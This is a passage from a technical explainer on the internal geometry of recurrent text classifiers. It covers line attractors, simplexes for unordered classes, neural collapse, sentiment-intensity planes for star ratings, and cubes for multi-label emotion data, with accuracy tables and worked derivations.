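Here $\beta(x) = w^\top J^{inp}|_{h^*}x$ is the word's usual weight and $\beta^p_{mod}(x) = w^\top A^p x$ is an extra weight that applies only while the state is displaced. The displacement is now the only quantity that requires running the network. Since it decays after each modifier, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo replaced it with a decaying exponential. Let $g_m(t)$ be the sum of $\alpha_m e^{-s/\tau_m}$ over all occurrences of modifier $m$ so far, where $s$ is the number of words since each occurrence. The score of a review becomes

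$$b + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\beta(x_t) + \sum_{p=1}^{3}\sum_{m=1}^{400} g_m(t)\,\beta^p_{mod}(x_t)\Big]$$

This is a bag-of-words model with 400 modifiers, each with a strength $\alpha_m$ and a time constant $\tau_m$. It has no hidden state. The researchers trained all of its parameters on labelled reviews instead of copying them from the GRU.

In a simpler version, the modifiers scale the ordinary weights, so each word counts $1 + \sum_m g_m(t)$ times its usual weight. This is the two-number sketch from the discussion of negation, with a separate decay rate for each modifier. To account for the first and last words, the researchers added artificial markers at both ends of the review and treated them as modifiers, with the end marker acting on the words before it.

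The published formula is more restrictive than the bilinear model. Because $g_m(t)$ doesn't depend on $p$, the three extra weights of a word always occur as a sum, so a single extra weight could produce the same scores. All 400 modifiers therefore share one pattern of effects and differ only in sign, strength and duration. In the bilinear model, "zero" can mainly affect "stars" while "not" mainly affects adjectives, but in the published formula both words have to change "stars" and "good" in the same proportions.

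### Accuracy on Yelp and IMDB

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added the terms in stages. The last column gives the share of the GRU's lead over the bag-of-words model on Yelp that each version recovers:

| Model (2020) | Yelp | IMDB | Share of GRU's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% | 0% |
| With first and last words, ordinary weights | 93.99% | 89.57% | 19% |
| With first and last words, extra weights | 94.37% | 89.60% | 35% |
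| With modifiers, ordinary weights | 94.76% | 89.90% | 52% |
| With modifiers, extra weights | 95.40% | 90.68% | 81% |
| With modifiers and first and last words, extra weights | 95.63% | 90.75% | 91% |

The GRU scored 95.84% on Yelp, so the full model recovers

$$\frac{95.63 - 93.57}{95.84 - 93.57} = \frac{2.06}{2.27} \approx 91\%$$

of its lead. More than half of the lead takes only 800 additional parameters, a strength and a time constant for each modifier. That is very few next to the tens of thousands of word weights that the model already has.

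First and last words add 0.80 points to the plain bag-of-words model but only 0.23 to the model that already includes modifiers, so the two kinds of term correct some of the same mistakes. The 0.23-point gain is close to the 0.17 and 0.05 points that the GRU lost in the two removal tests. On IMDB, first and last words add at most 0.13 points to the plain model, much as the 2002 study of film reviews would suggest.

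For comparison, these are the accuracies of the recurrent networks and the plain bag-of-words model in both studies:

| Model | Yelp, 2019 | Yelp, 2020 | IMDB, 2019 | IMDB, 2020 | Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 93.57% | 88.53% | 89.47% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla | 92.96% | 92.96% | 87.08% | 89.55% | 78.09% |
| Update-gate | 95.67% | 95.67% | 87.96% | 89.43% | 77.74% |
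| GRU | 95.84% | 95.84% | 86.86% | 89.63% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 95.05% | 86.93% | 91.59% | 80.09% |

The networks' Yelp scores in the 2019 and 2020 studies are identical to two decimal places, so the 2020 study probably reused the 2019 networks. If so, its Yelp scores are not an independent replication.

The IMDB results don't fit the Yelp results well. In the 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the bag-of-words model beat all four recurrent networks, so there was no network lead to explain. In 2020, the full augmented model beat the GRU by 1.12 points but fell 0.84 points short of the LSTM, recovering about 60% of the LSTM's lead over plain counting. The same calculation for the GRU gives 800%, which is meaningless because the GRU's lead is only 0.16 points. The 91% on Yelp therefore applies only to one network on one dataset.

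Changes in training also shift accuracy by more than most of the differences in the table. Between the two studies, accuracy on IMDB rose by 4.66 points for the LSTM and 2.77 for the GRU, with the same architectures. Each score comes from the single network that performed best in validation, so the tables don't show how much scores vary between runs.

*Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* does report averages over three runs. On IMDB, the GRU scored 87.2% and the LSTM 88.7%. A simpler network scored 89.6%, and it also came out slightly ahead on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with 85.3% against 84.9% and 84.4%. Its update is linear in the state,

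$$h_t = g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$$

but the matrix $A$ depends on the current word. The bilinear model leads to an update of the same form, because adding the recurrent Jacobian and collecting everything that multiplies the old displacement gives

$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{inp}x_t + \Big[J^{rec} + \sum_p (A^p x_t)(m^p)^\top\Big]\Delta h_{t-1}$$

So products of state and word, without any other nonlinearity in the state, are enough to match gated networks on these two datasets.

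The same work suggests why counting does so well on IMDB. A position-weighted sum of word vectors and a small transformer both had trouble with negated negative adjectives, yet both scored about 88% on IMDB. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, they scored lower than the gated networks, and the work proposes that this is because negation is common in the treebank but not in IMDB. That can't be the whole explanation, since adding the modifier terms raised the bag-of-words model's score on IMDB by 1.21 points in 2020.

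### Matching accuracy and matching mechanisms

The augmented model shows that word weights, decaying modifiers and some emphasis on the start and end of a review are enough to reach most of the GRU's accuracy on Yelp. It doesn't show that the GRU works this way, because quite different methods reach similar scores. In *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) averaged learned vectors for the words in a review and applied a linear classifier to the average. This scored 93.8% on a slightly different split of the Yelp data. Adding vectors for pairs of adjacent words raised the score to 95.7%, between those of the augmented model and the GRU. That classifier has no decaying modifiers. It has a separate vector for "not good", and "not" has no effect on words further away.

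Classifiers also get similar scores when most reviews are easy and the rest are hard for any method. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) reports that versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, which are far larger than these networks, labelled French and Japanese product reviews with 95.4% to 96.8% accuracy. The comparison is rough because the data are different, but we can infer little about how two classifiers work from a gap of 0.2 points near 96%.

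*Implicit N-grams* also derives the same word-dependent linear update from a trained GRU or LSTM instead of training it from scratch. The derived update's predictions of the next hidden state were off by 15% for the GRU and 33% for the LSTM, and by more under weaker regularisation. So the simpler network matches the accuracy of the gated ones without closely reproducing what they do. Similarly, in the 2019 study, the linear model trained on the task did well, but the one derived from the LSTM did not.

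A better comparison would look at individual reviews. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring whether two classifiers make mistakes on the same inputs. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on a fraction

$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

of the inputs. Error consistency is the observed fraction $c_{obs}$ corrected for this chance agreement:

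$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

$\kappa$ is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. On 40,000 reviews, the GRU makes about 1,664 errors and the full augmented model about 1,748. If these errors were independent, the models would share about 73 of them and still agree on 91.8% of the labels. If they shared 1,000, they would agree on 96.5% and $\kappa$ would be 0.57. The accuracy table is compatible with any number of shared errors from 0 to 1,664, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo didn't report how often the two models agree.

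Even a high $\kappa$ would not prove that the GRU and the augmented model use the same strategy. Geirhos and colleagues point out that shared errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since two different sorting algorithms always produce the same output. The GRU, the augmented model and the word-pair classifier would probably all make errors on sarcastic or mislabelled reviews. A more informative test would be whether the GRU shares more errors with the augmented model than with the word-pair classifier.

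Good performance on an integration task doesn't prove that a network has a line attractor. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to add up one of two noisy signals, depending on context. They then trained more networks on the same task, penalising activity that linearly predicted the first network's activity. These networks still learned to integrate, but with oscillating activity instead of slow points. All 40 networks trained without the penalty did develop a line attractor, across ten random seeds and four scales of initial weights, so ordinary training clearly favours that solution on this task. Not every task has such a clear favourite. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different mechanisms among networks trained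 on the same task, some of which showed up only when the researchers tested the networks beyond their training conditions.

Unfamiliar inputs are also a good test of simplified models. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets, then reduced part of their internal representation to as few as four dimensions. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but their predictions differed considerably on new ones. The gap was smaller where many local cues contribute to a prediction, as they do in sentiment classification, so the augmented model may match its network on unfamiliar text more closely than the simplified bracket models matched theirs.

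Shuffled reviews would be an easy first test of whether the augmented model works the same way as the GRU. The GRU loses about 4 points on them, so a model that works the same way should lose about as much, and on the same reviews. Phrases such as "zero stars" and "not extremely good" would be a harder test, because the augmented model gives all modifiers one shared pattern and adds their effects, while the GRU can treat each combination differently.

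## Several unordered classes: the simplex

A network that labels reviews as positive or negative needs only one running total, because evidence for one label is evidence against the other. News articles can belong to any one of several categories with no natural order, such as sports, business and world news. Aitken and colleagues found that networks trained on $N$ such classes keep $N-1$ running totals rather than one for each class.

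They tested this on an artificial language of $N+1$ words, with one evidence word for each of the $N$ classes and one neutral word. They generated random phrases and labelled each with the class whose evidence word occurred most often. For example, a phrase with five occurrences of the first evidence word, three of the second and one of the third belongs to the first class. Word order and neutral words don't affect the label, so counting the evidence words solves the task exactly.

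In tests with up to 10 classes, the hidden states of the trained networks occupied about $N-1$ dimensions, where $N$ is the number of classes. The states formed a triangle with three classes and a tetrahedron with four. These shapes are simplexes, and the line attractor of the sentiment networks is the two-class case, a segment with one label at each end. The states would spread over $N$ dimensions if the networks kept one total per class, but in their conference slides, Aitken and colleagues describe the $N-1$ dimensions as storing relative scores for the classes.

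### Why one total is redundant

During training, the softmax function turns the network's $N$ scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^c$, which cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between scores, and $N$ scores have $N-1$ independent differences.

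Suppose each class's score is its count of evidence words. Counts of (5, 3, 1) give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. One more evidence word for each class makes the counts (6, 4, 2), and the probabilities stay the same. Subtracting the average count from every entry removes the redundant part. The average is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second, so both become (2, 0, −2). The entries then add up to zero, so any two determine the third. The subtraction projects the space of counts along the direction (1, 1, 1) onto a plane perpendicular to it.

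The projection also changes what a single word does. An evidence word for the first of three classes adds (1, 0, 0) to the counts, which becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). In general, a word for class $i$ contributes

$$\tilde e_i = e_i - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones. Each $\tilde e_i$ has a squared length of $1 - 1/N$, and any two of them have an inner product of $-1/N$. Dividing the second number by the first gives the cosine of the angle between them, $-1/(N-1)$. So the $N$ vectors have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and they point to the corners of a regular simplex.

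The texts fill the inside of that simplex. If a text contains $n_i$ evidence words for class $i$, its projected position is $\sum_i n_i \tilde e_i$. If it has at most $L$ evidence words, this position lies in a simplex with corners at $L\tilde e_i$. A text reaches a corner only if all $L$ words are evidence for the same class, and it is at the centre when it has equal numbers of evidence words for every class.

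The readout vectors can follow the same pattern. The inner product of $\tilde e_i$ with the projected counts is exactly the count for class $i$ minus the average, so a readout vector along $\tilde e_i$ recovers the relative score for that class. This predicts an angle of $\arccos(-1/(N-1))$ between any two readout vectors:

| Classes | Shape | Dimensions | Angle between readout vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
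| 2 | Segment | 1 | 180° |
| 3 | Triangle | 2 | 120° |
| 4 | Tetrahedron | 3 | 109.5° |
| 5 | Simplex with 5 corners | 4 | 104.5° |
| 10 | Simplex with 10 corners | 9 | 96.4° |

A network that stored $N$ separate totals along perpendicular axes could have readout vectors at 90° to each other for any number of classes. This angle differs from the simplex's by 30° for three classes but by only about 6° for ten, so with many classes the number of dimensions distinguishes the two designs better.

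A network needs at least $N-1$ totals to count exactly. Suppose a network with four classes keeps two totals instead of three, so that its state lies in a plane, and words for the four classes push the state right, up, left and down. Evidence for opposite classes then cancels. Counts of (6, 2, 5, 0) put the state one step to the right and two steps up, so the second class gets the highest score even though the first has three times as many words. Such a network would still do well if texts seldom contained strong evidence for two opposite classes, which may be why the tetrahedron for AG News flattens into a square under stronger regularisation.

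### Does a network have to drop the extra total?

The softmax argument shows that $N-1$ totals are enough, but not that a network must drop the last one. A network that stored all three counts separately would produce the same probabilities and the same training loss as one that stored only their differences. Qian and Pehlevan showed that a task can have very different solutions. On a memory task, their reference network had a fixed point at each corner of a cube. One of the networks they trained to avoid that solution had no fixed points that stabilised any of the outputs. Its only fixed points were some saddles and two groups of unstable points with oscillating modes.

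The loss itself provides one reason why training is unlikely to build the extra total. For a text with the correct label $k$, the derivative of the loss with respect to score $i$ is $p_i$, minus 1 if $i = k$. These derivatives add up to zero. The gradient with respect to the final hidden state is therefore

$$\sum_i (p_i - \delta_{ik})\, w_i = \sum_i (p_i - \delta_{ik})(w_i - \bar w)$$

where $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 if $i=k$ and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is the readout vector for class $i$ and $\bar w$ is the average of all the readout vectors. The vectors $w_i - \bar w$ span at most $N-1$ dimensions. At any given moment, the training signal that reaches the final state is confined to those dimensions, so a common total gets no direct support. A network that starts with small random weights has no slow mode to hold such a total, and training has little reason to create one. But if the initial weights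 happened to preserve some of the common total, the loss wouldn't remove it either.

Regularisation can. The usual form is weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the weights and so shrinks them slightly at every step. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derived its effect on the readout vectors from a symmetry. Adding the same vector to every readout vector adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient can't have a component in such a direction, so in the limit of very small training steps the sum of the readout vectors stays at its random starting value. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, it shrinks over training time $s$:

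$$\sum_i w_i(s) = e^{-\lambda s}\sum_i w_i(0)$$

The formula does not depend on the data or the task. Kunin and colleagues found that it almost perfectly matched measurements taken while training an image classifier. It applies to gradient descent, but does not hold exactly for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of each weight separately. Once the sum has reached zero, the average score no longer depends on the hidden state.

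Weight decay also discourages keeping the extra total. Readout vectors along $\tilde e_i$ produce the same score differences as perpendicular ones of length 1, but their squared length is only $1 - 1/N$. This reduces the penalty by a third with three classes and by a tenth with ten. Removing the total can shrink the hidden state even more. For example, (5, 3, 1) becomes (2, 0, −2), and the squared length falls from 35 to 8. Weight decay doesn't penalise the hidden state directly, but smaller weights generally produce smaller states.

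Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, proved that regularisation forces the simplex in a simplified model. The model leaves out the network that produces the final states. It treats the final state of each training example as a free variable and penalises the squared size of these states as well as that of the readout vectors. If all classes have the same number of examples and the state has at least as many dimensions as there are classes, every solution with the lowest possible loss has three properties:

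- The readout vectors form a regular simplex.
- Each final state is a scaled copy of the readout vector for its class.
- The final states average to zero across the classes, so no common component is left.

They also showed that when the state has more dimensions than there are classes, every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. Any other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle that gradient descent can escape.

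The final states of a recurrent network are more constrained, because the same function $F$ has to produce all of them one word at a time. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) also notes that results of this kind come from explicitly stated optimisation models. These models differ in how few dimensions regularisation favours. In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating studied versions with several layers and proved that the full simplex is generally not the best solution for them, because L2 regularisation favours even fewer dimensions. They argue that networks often end up with a simplex anyway because it is more prevalent in the loss landscape than other candidate solutions.

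Regularisation therefore gives a network a good reason not to keep $N$ totals, but it doesn't explain why the number should stop falling at $N-1$. In the artificial language, a network with fewer than $N-1$ totals would mislabel some phrases, but a network trained on natural text may not need that many.

### News articles and encyclopedia entries

Aitken and colleagues found the same shapes in networks trained on natural text at ordinary levels of regularisation, even though natural words vary in how much evidence they carry and can favour more than one class. They first trained networks on three of the four AG News categories: world, sports and business. The hidden states formed a triangle, with a readout vector pointing to each corner. In one example, the hidden state moves towards the sports corner as the network processes a report about the Olympic champion Kostas Kederis leaving hospital.

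Individual words push the state in the directions that counting requires. "Football", for example, moves it towards the sports corner. Under the projection, this also counts against the other two categories, since the relative score for sports rises by two units for every unit that each of the others falls. A word that is equally common in world and business articles but rare in sports articles adds (1, 1, 0) to the counts for world, business and sports. The projection turns this into (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), which is exactly the opposite of the change from a sports word. A position in the triangle can therefore represent that an article is probably not about sports without favouring world or business.

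Networks trained on all four AG News categories formed a tetrahedron, as did networks trained on four categories from DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts. These results usefully extend the triangle result, because four classes could have been arranged differently in three dimensions. But four classes is still far fewer than the ten in the artificial language.

The linear approximation provides a separate check on the number of totals. A triangle of fixed points requires two modes with eigenvalues close to 1, because the state must stay where a push in any direction within the plane leaves it, and a tetrahedron requires three. Aitken and colleagues found two or three slow modes within the set of slow points. This count can include a total that principal component analysis misses because the state moves too little in its direction.

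AG News texts are much shorter than Yelp reviews, so the modes don't have to be as slow. Over an AG News text of average length (35 words), a mode with a time constant of 200 words retains as much of the first word's contribution as a mode with a time constant of 1,000 words does over a Yelp review. For a DBPedia abstract of average length (56 words), the equivalent time constant is 320 words.

The counting argument holds even if the simplex for natural text is irregular. Business and technology articles probably share more vocabulary than business and sports articles, so a network could place the business and technology corners closer together. Aitken and colleagues traced the number of dimensions to such patterns in word use with latent semantic analysis, which finds the main patterns of words occurring together in texts.

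### Neural collapse: the same shape without recurrence

Two months before Aitken and colleagues published their study, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, reported simplexes in networks that don't process sequences at all. They trained 480 image classifiers, using three types of network and seven datasets, and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. During this last phase, four things happened to the features, the vectors in the last layer before the readout:

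- The features of all training images in a class converged to the average for that class.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, became equal in length, with equal angles between them.
- The readout vectors lined up with the class averages.
- Choosing the class with the highest score became equivalent to choosing the class with the nearest average.

They called this neural collapse. The final arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame, and they defined its standard form as the columns of

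$$M = \sqrt{\frac{N}{N-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Apart from the scale factor in front, column $i$ is $\tilde e_i$, the projected push from an evidence word. So neural collapse predicts the same angles between readout vectors as the counting argument does, without any counting.

Simplex-shaped readout vectors and class averages are therefore weak evidence that a recurrent network integrates. Zhu, Ding and colleagues found neural collapse even in networks trained on images with random labels, where the images in a class share no evidence that a network could add up. The loss function and the flexibility of the network are enough to produce the simplex.

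The angles are also easy to overinterpret. As Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out, the average cosine is $-1/(N-1)$ for any set of $N$ vectors with equal lengths that add up to zero. To see why, expand the squared length of their sum. If each vector has length $r$,

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i w_i\Big\|^2 = N r^2 + N(N-1)\,r^2\,\overline{\cos\theta}$$

and solving for the average cosine gives $-1/(N-1)$. Abrahao withdrew earlier claims of a simplex in language models for this reason.

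The identity fixes the angles for three vectors but not for four. Three vectors of equal length that add up to zero must be 120° apart, so measuring the angles adds no information. Four such vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron or a square. In a square, four of the six pairs are at 90° and two are at 180°, which gives an average cosine of −1/3, the same as in a tetrahedron. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check how much the angles vary or count the dimensions the vectors span.

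Counting predicts a regular simplex only if the evidence for every class comes in equal units, as it does in the artificial language. The neural collapse optimisation results of Zhu, Ding and colleagues give a reason why balanced classes would end up equally spaced even when their words differ in strength.

A simplex with $N$ corners needs $N-1$ dimensions, so a state with $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d+1$ classes. A news classifier with 256 units and four classes is far below this limit, but a language model chooses the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary too large for a full simplex. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained transformers with at most 1,024 dimensions on simple children's stories containing 29,233 different tokens. As the models grew and trained for longer, the class averages spread more evenly over a sphere, though their direct alignment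 with the readout vectors did not improve. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) describes features that still collapse when the classes far outnumber the dimensions, but onto geometric figures other than a simplex.

Language models also keep a lot of variation within each class. In 13 of the 14 pretrained models Abrahao studied, differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79% to 91% of the variance. In the other model, they accounted for 69%. Abrahao interprets this variation as stored information about the context rather than a sign of unfinished collapse. A recurrent classifier needs such variation too. Halfway through a sports article, the network has to distinguish weak evidence for sports from strong evidence, because the remaining words may favour another category.

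The two accounts make different predictions here. Under complete neural collapse, the final states of all training texts would sit at the corners of the simplex. In the networks that Aitken and colleagues trained, the final states of test documents were spread across the triangle. This alone doesn't rule out collapse on the training texts, because test examples can remain spread out even when the training examples have collapsed, as *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports for an image classifier.

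The movement of the state without input is more informative. Aitken and colleagues mapped the speed of this movement across the simplex and found that it was low throughout the interior and lowest at the corners. Neural collapse concerns only the states at the end of the computation, so it cannot be used to predict this speed. A network with one strong attractor at each corner could have perfectly arranged readout vectors and class averages, but a state left in the interior would soon move to a corner. An integrator needs this movement to be slow in the interior, because it stores each partial total as a position there.

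The low speed at the corners is also consistent with a mixture of the two. Speed doesn't show the direction of drift, so the interior states could be moving very slowly towards the corners. Over 35 words, this drift might hardly change the label, and the network would in practice still be counting. But over several hundred words, it could turn a narrow lead for one category into apparent certainty.

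## Star ratings and overlapping labels: planes, cubes and what sets the dimension

Aitken and colleagues found that networks trained on the one-to-five-star labels of Yelp and Amazon reviews kept their hidden states close to a plane. On Yelp, two dimensions accounted for over 98% of the variance. If the ratings were unordered, like news categories, they would call for a simplex with five corners, which takes four dimensions. States spread evenly over that simplex would have only half their variance in any two dimensions. But star ratings are ordered, since a four-star review has more in common with a five-star review than with a one-star review. If the order were all that mattered, a line would seem to be enough, with one star at one end and five at the other.

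One axis of the plane roughly tracks sentiment, from bad to good. The other roughly tracks intensity, from lukewarm to extreme.

### Why a single total falls short

Having five labels doesn't in itself require a second total. Let $s$ be a running total of sentiment, and give the rating of $k$ stars the score

$$y_k = (k-3)\,s - \tfrac{1}{2}(k-3)^2$$

The rating $k$ for which $k-3$ is closest to the total $s$ gets the highest score, so a total near −2 gives one star and a total near 0 gives three. A straight line of slow points could therefore support all five ratings.

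A single sentiment total loses some of the evidence that words provide about a star rating. Suppose "horrible" has a sentiment of −3, "poor" −2, "okay" 0 and "awesome" +3. Two uses of "horrible" add up to the same total as three uses of "poor", although "horrible" suggests one star and "poor" suggests two. "Okay" never changes the total, although it is good evidence for three stars and against both one and five. A review that contains "horrible" and "awesome" has the same total as one that contains only "okay".

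A second score for each word solves these problems. Give "horrible" and "awesome" an intensity of +1, "poor" −1 and "okay" −2. Let positive intensity favour the extreme ratings and negative intensity the middle ones, by adding the following to the scores for one to five stars:

$$\text{sentiment}\times(-2,-1,0,1,2) \;+\; \text{intensity}\times(2,-1,-2,-1,2)$$

| Words in the review | Total sentiment | Total intensity | Highest score |
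|---|---|---|---|
| Two "horrible" | −6 | +2 | 1 star |
| Three "poor" | −6 | −3 | 2 stars |
| Two "horrible", three "okay" | −6 | −4 | 2 stars |
| One "okay" | 0 | −2 | 3 stars |
| One "horrible", one "awesome" | 0 | +2 | 1 and 5 stars tie |

Aitken and colleagues tested both kinds of scoring in artificial languages with ordered classes. When words had only a sentiment score, networks trained on three classes formed a bent line, which did not match the networks trained on real reviews well. Giving words both sentiment and intensity scores produced a good match. The bend presumably helps because it lets the network's state raise the middle class's score above those of both extremes. On a straight line, only the constant in the middle class's score can do this.

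This comparison shows that two scores per word are enough to produce the plane. It doesn't establish that real words have two such scores, but a study of review vocabulary suggests that many do. Potts (2011), in *Developing adjective scales from user-supplied textual metadata*, measured how the frequency of a word changes with the rating in about 1.4 million IMDB reviews, which run from one to ten stars. "Amazing" is about equally frequent in reviews with one to five stars, then becomes about five times as frequent by ten stars. A slope alone can't describe that pattern, so Potts added a curvature term. With ratings rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5, some of the fitted values are:

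| Word | Slope | Curvature | Fitted frequency is highest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | −2.42 | +1.07 | 1 star |
| Disappointing | −1.74 | −4.43 | Between 3 and 4 stars |
| Somewhat | +0.33 | −4.02 | About 6 stars |
| Absolutely | −0.22 | +3.45 | Both ends of the scale |

The slope corresponds to sentiment and the curvature to intensity. "Absolutely" conveys almost only intensity, and "somewhat" almost only mildness. A slope alone fits some words, such as "great" and "bad" in the IMDB data. These fits support a second dimension but don't rule out more, because the curve has only two adjustable terms.

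The second axis may also be a statistical artifact. Methods such as principal component analysis often turn data with a single underlying order into an arch, which takes up two dimensions on a plot even though one number is enough to identify a position along it. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) finds such an arch, or "horseshoe", among members of the US House of Representatives placed by their votes, and cites ecological data from Belgium in which the arch closely followed altitude.

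The example words form an arch of this kind. From "horrible" through "poor" and "okay" to "awesome", intensity falls and then rises again, so a word's place in the order determines its intensity. "Intensity" might therefore be just a name for the curvature of one scale. But a network that adds up words still needs to track total intensity as well as total sentiment, because sums of points on an arch don't stay on the arch. For example, "okay" alone has the same total sentiment as "horrible" and "awesome" together, but the opposite total intensity.

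### Predicting the dimension from word counts

Aitken and colleagues used latent semantic analysis to estimate the number of totals from the training texts alone. They made a table with a row for each word and a column for each class, where each entry is the number of times the word occurs in texts of that class. Each column thus lists the evidence for one class, and classes with strongly correlated columns share much of their evidence.

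Here is an invented table for five words:

| Word | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horrible | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Okay | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Good | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Awesome | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

A word that is equally common in every class favours none of them, so subtract each row's average:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 2 & -2 & -4 & -4\\ 2 & 3 & 2 & -1 & -6\\ -4 & 2 & 4 & 2 & -4\\ -6 & -1 & 2 & 3 & 2\\ -4 & -4 & -2 & 2 & 8\end{pmatrix}$$

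Singular value decomposition writes $M$ as a sum of patterns. Each pattern is a list of word weights multiplied by a list of class weights, and its singular value measures its strength. Two patterns reproduce this matrix exactly:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}-3\\-2\\0\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}(-2,-1,0,1,2) + \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\-2\\-1\\1\end{pmatrix}(2,-1,-2,-1,2)$$

These are the sentiment and intensity scores from the review example. The singular value of each pattern is the Euclidean length of its word list times that of its class list, which gives $\sqrt{26 \times 10} \approx 16.1$ for sentiment and $\sqrt{8 \times 14} \approx 10.6$ for intensity. The other three singular values are zero. Sentiment accounts for 70% of the squared total and intensity for 30%, so the predicted attractor is a plane.

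Suppose instead that the five classes are unordered and each has its own word, which occurs 20 times in that class and nowhere else. After subtracting the row averages, the matrix has four singular values of 20 and one of zero, so the same calculation predicts the four-dimensional simplex. Both tables have five classes and differ only in how much the classes' vocabularies overlap.

Singular values computed from real counts are never exactly zero, so someone has to decide which are large enough to matter. The result also depends on how the calculation treats classes of different sizes. In Potts's data, one-star reviews contain 2,881 uses of "amazing" and two-star reviews only 1,277, but the frequency per word is 0.0001 in both. Using raw counts would introduce a difference that reflects only the amount of text.

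Later theory gives a reason to expect networks to follow such patterns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analysed a simplified language model that treats the vector for each context as a free variable. As the weight penalty approaches zero, the directions of the learned vectors come to depend on a centred table of which words follow which contexts. In a small dataset of sentences about organisms, the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. In a related model with squared error, they showed that training learns patterns with larger singular values faster.

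In the ratings example, a network that learned this way would pick up sentiment before intensity. However, Zhao and Thrampoulidis's table records only whether a word ever follows a context, not how often, and its contexts are entire word sequences rather than classes. Their result supports the idea that singular patterns shape a network's geometry, but it doesn't prove that class-by-word counts set the dimension in a recurrent classifier.

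### Labels that can occur together

A Reddit comment can express both surprise and amusement, or neither. For labels of this kind, a network makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each one and converts each score into its own probability:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y_i}}$$

$N$ independent labels need $N$ totals because adding the same amount to every score changes every probability. For example, raising two scores from 0 to 1 raises both probabilities from 50% to 73%. Evidence for one label also doesn't count against another. $N$ mutually exclusive classes need only $N-1$ totals, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their probabilities unchanged.

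Two independent labels give a square and three give a cube, with a corner for each combination of label values, whereas three exclusive classes give a triangle. Aitken and colleagues confirmed the square and the cube using artificial languages with independent labels.

Networks were also trained on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments. With two of its emotions, they used two dimensions, as predicted, whereas two exclusive classes would have given a line. With three emotions, the states were roughly two-dimensional instead of three-dimensional, which Aitken and colleagues attributed to class imbalance.

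Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) report in *GoEmotions* that admiration is 30 times as frequent as grief, even after they took steps to balance the comments. A measurement of dimension can miss a rare label that the network still tracks. Suppose three independent labels apply to 30%, 30% and 1% of comments, and each hidden state sits exactly at the corner of a unit cube that matches its labels. The variances along the three axes are then 0.21, 0.21 and 0.0099. The first two axes account for 97.7% of the total variance, so counting the dimensions needed to reach 95% would give two. The participation ratio would be 2.09.

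A second explanation fits the dataset just as well. Demszky and colleagues found that 83% of the comments had only one label. If every comment in a three-emotion training set had exactly one emotion, the answers would be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Those three corners of the cube form a triangle in a plane, so labels that could occur together would behave like exclusive classes. Comments with none of the three emotions would add a fourth corner outside that plane, and how much they restored the third dimension would depend on how common they were.

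Training on equal numbers of comments for each emotion would help to separate the explanations. The third dimension should appear if imbalance is the cause, but not if the cause is that the labels are nearly exclusive.

Noise in the labels may also blur the result. *Emo Pillars* (2025), a later project on emotion classification, lists rather low agreement between annotators among the drawbacks of GoEmotions. However, Demszky and colleagues found 27 statistically significant dimensions in the raters' judgments, one for each emotion. So the labels do carry enough information to tell the emotions apart, but a small network may not be able to do so from such short comments.

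### What a stronger weight penalty removes

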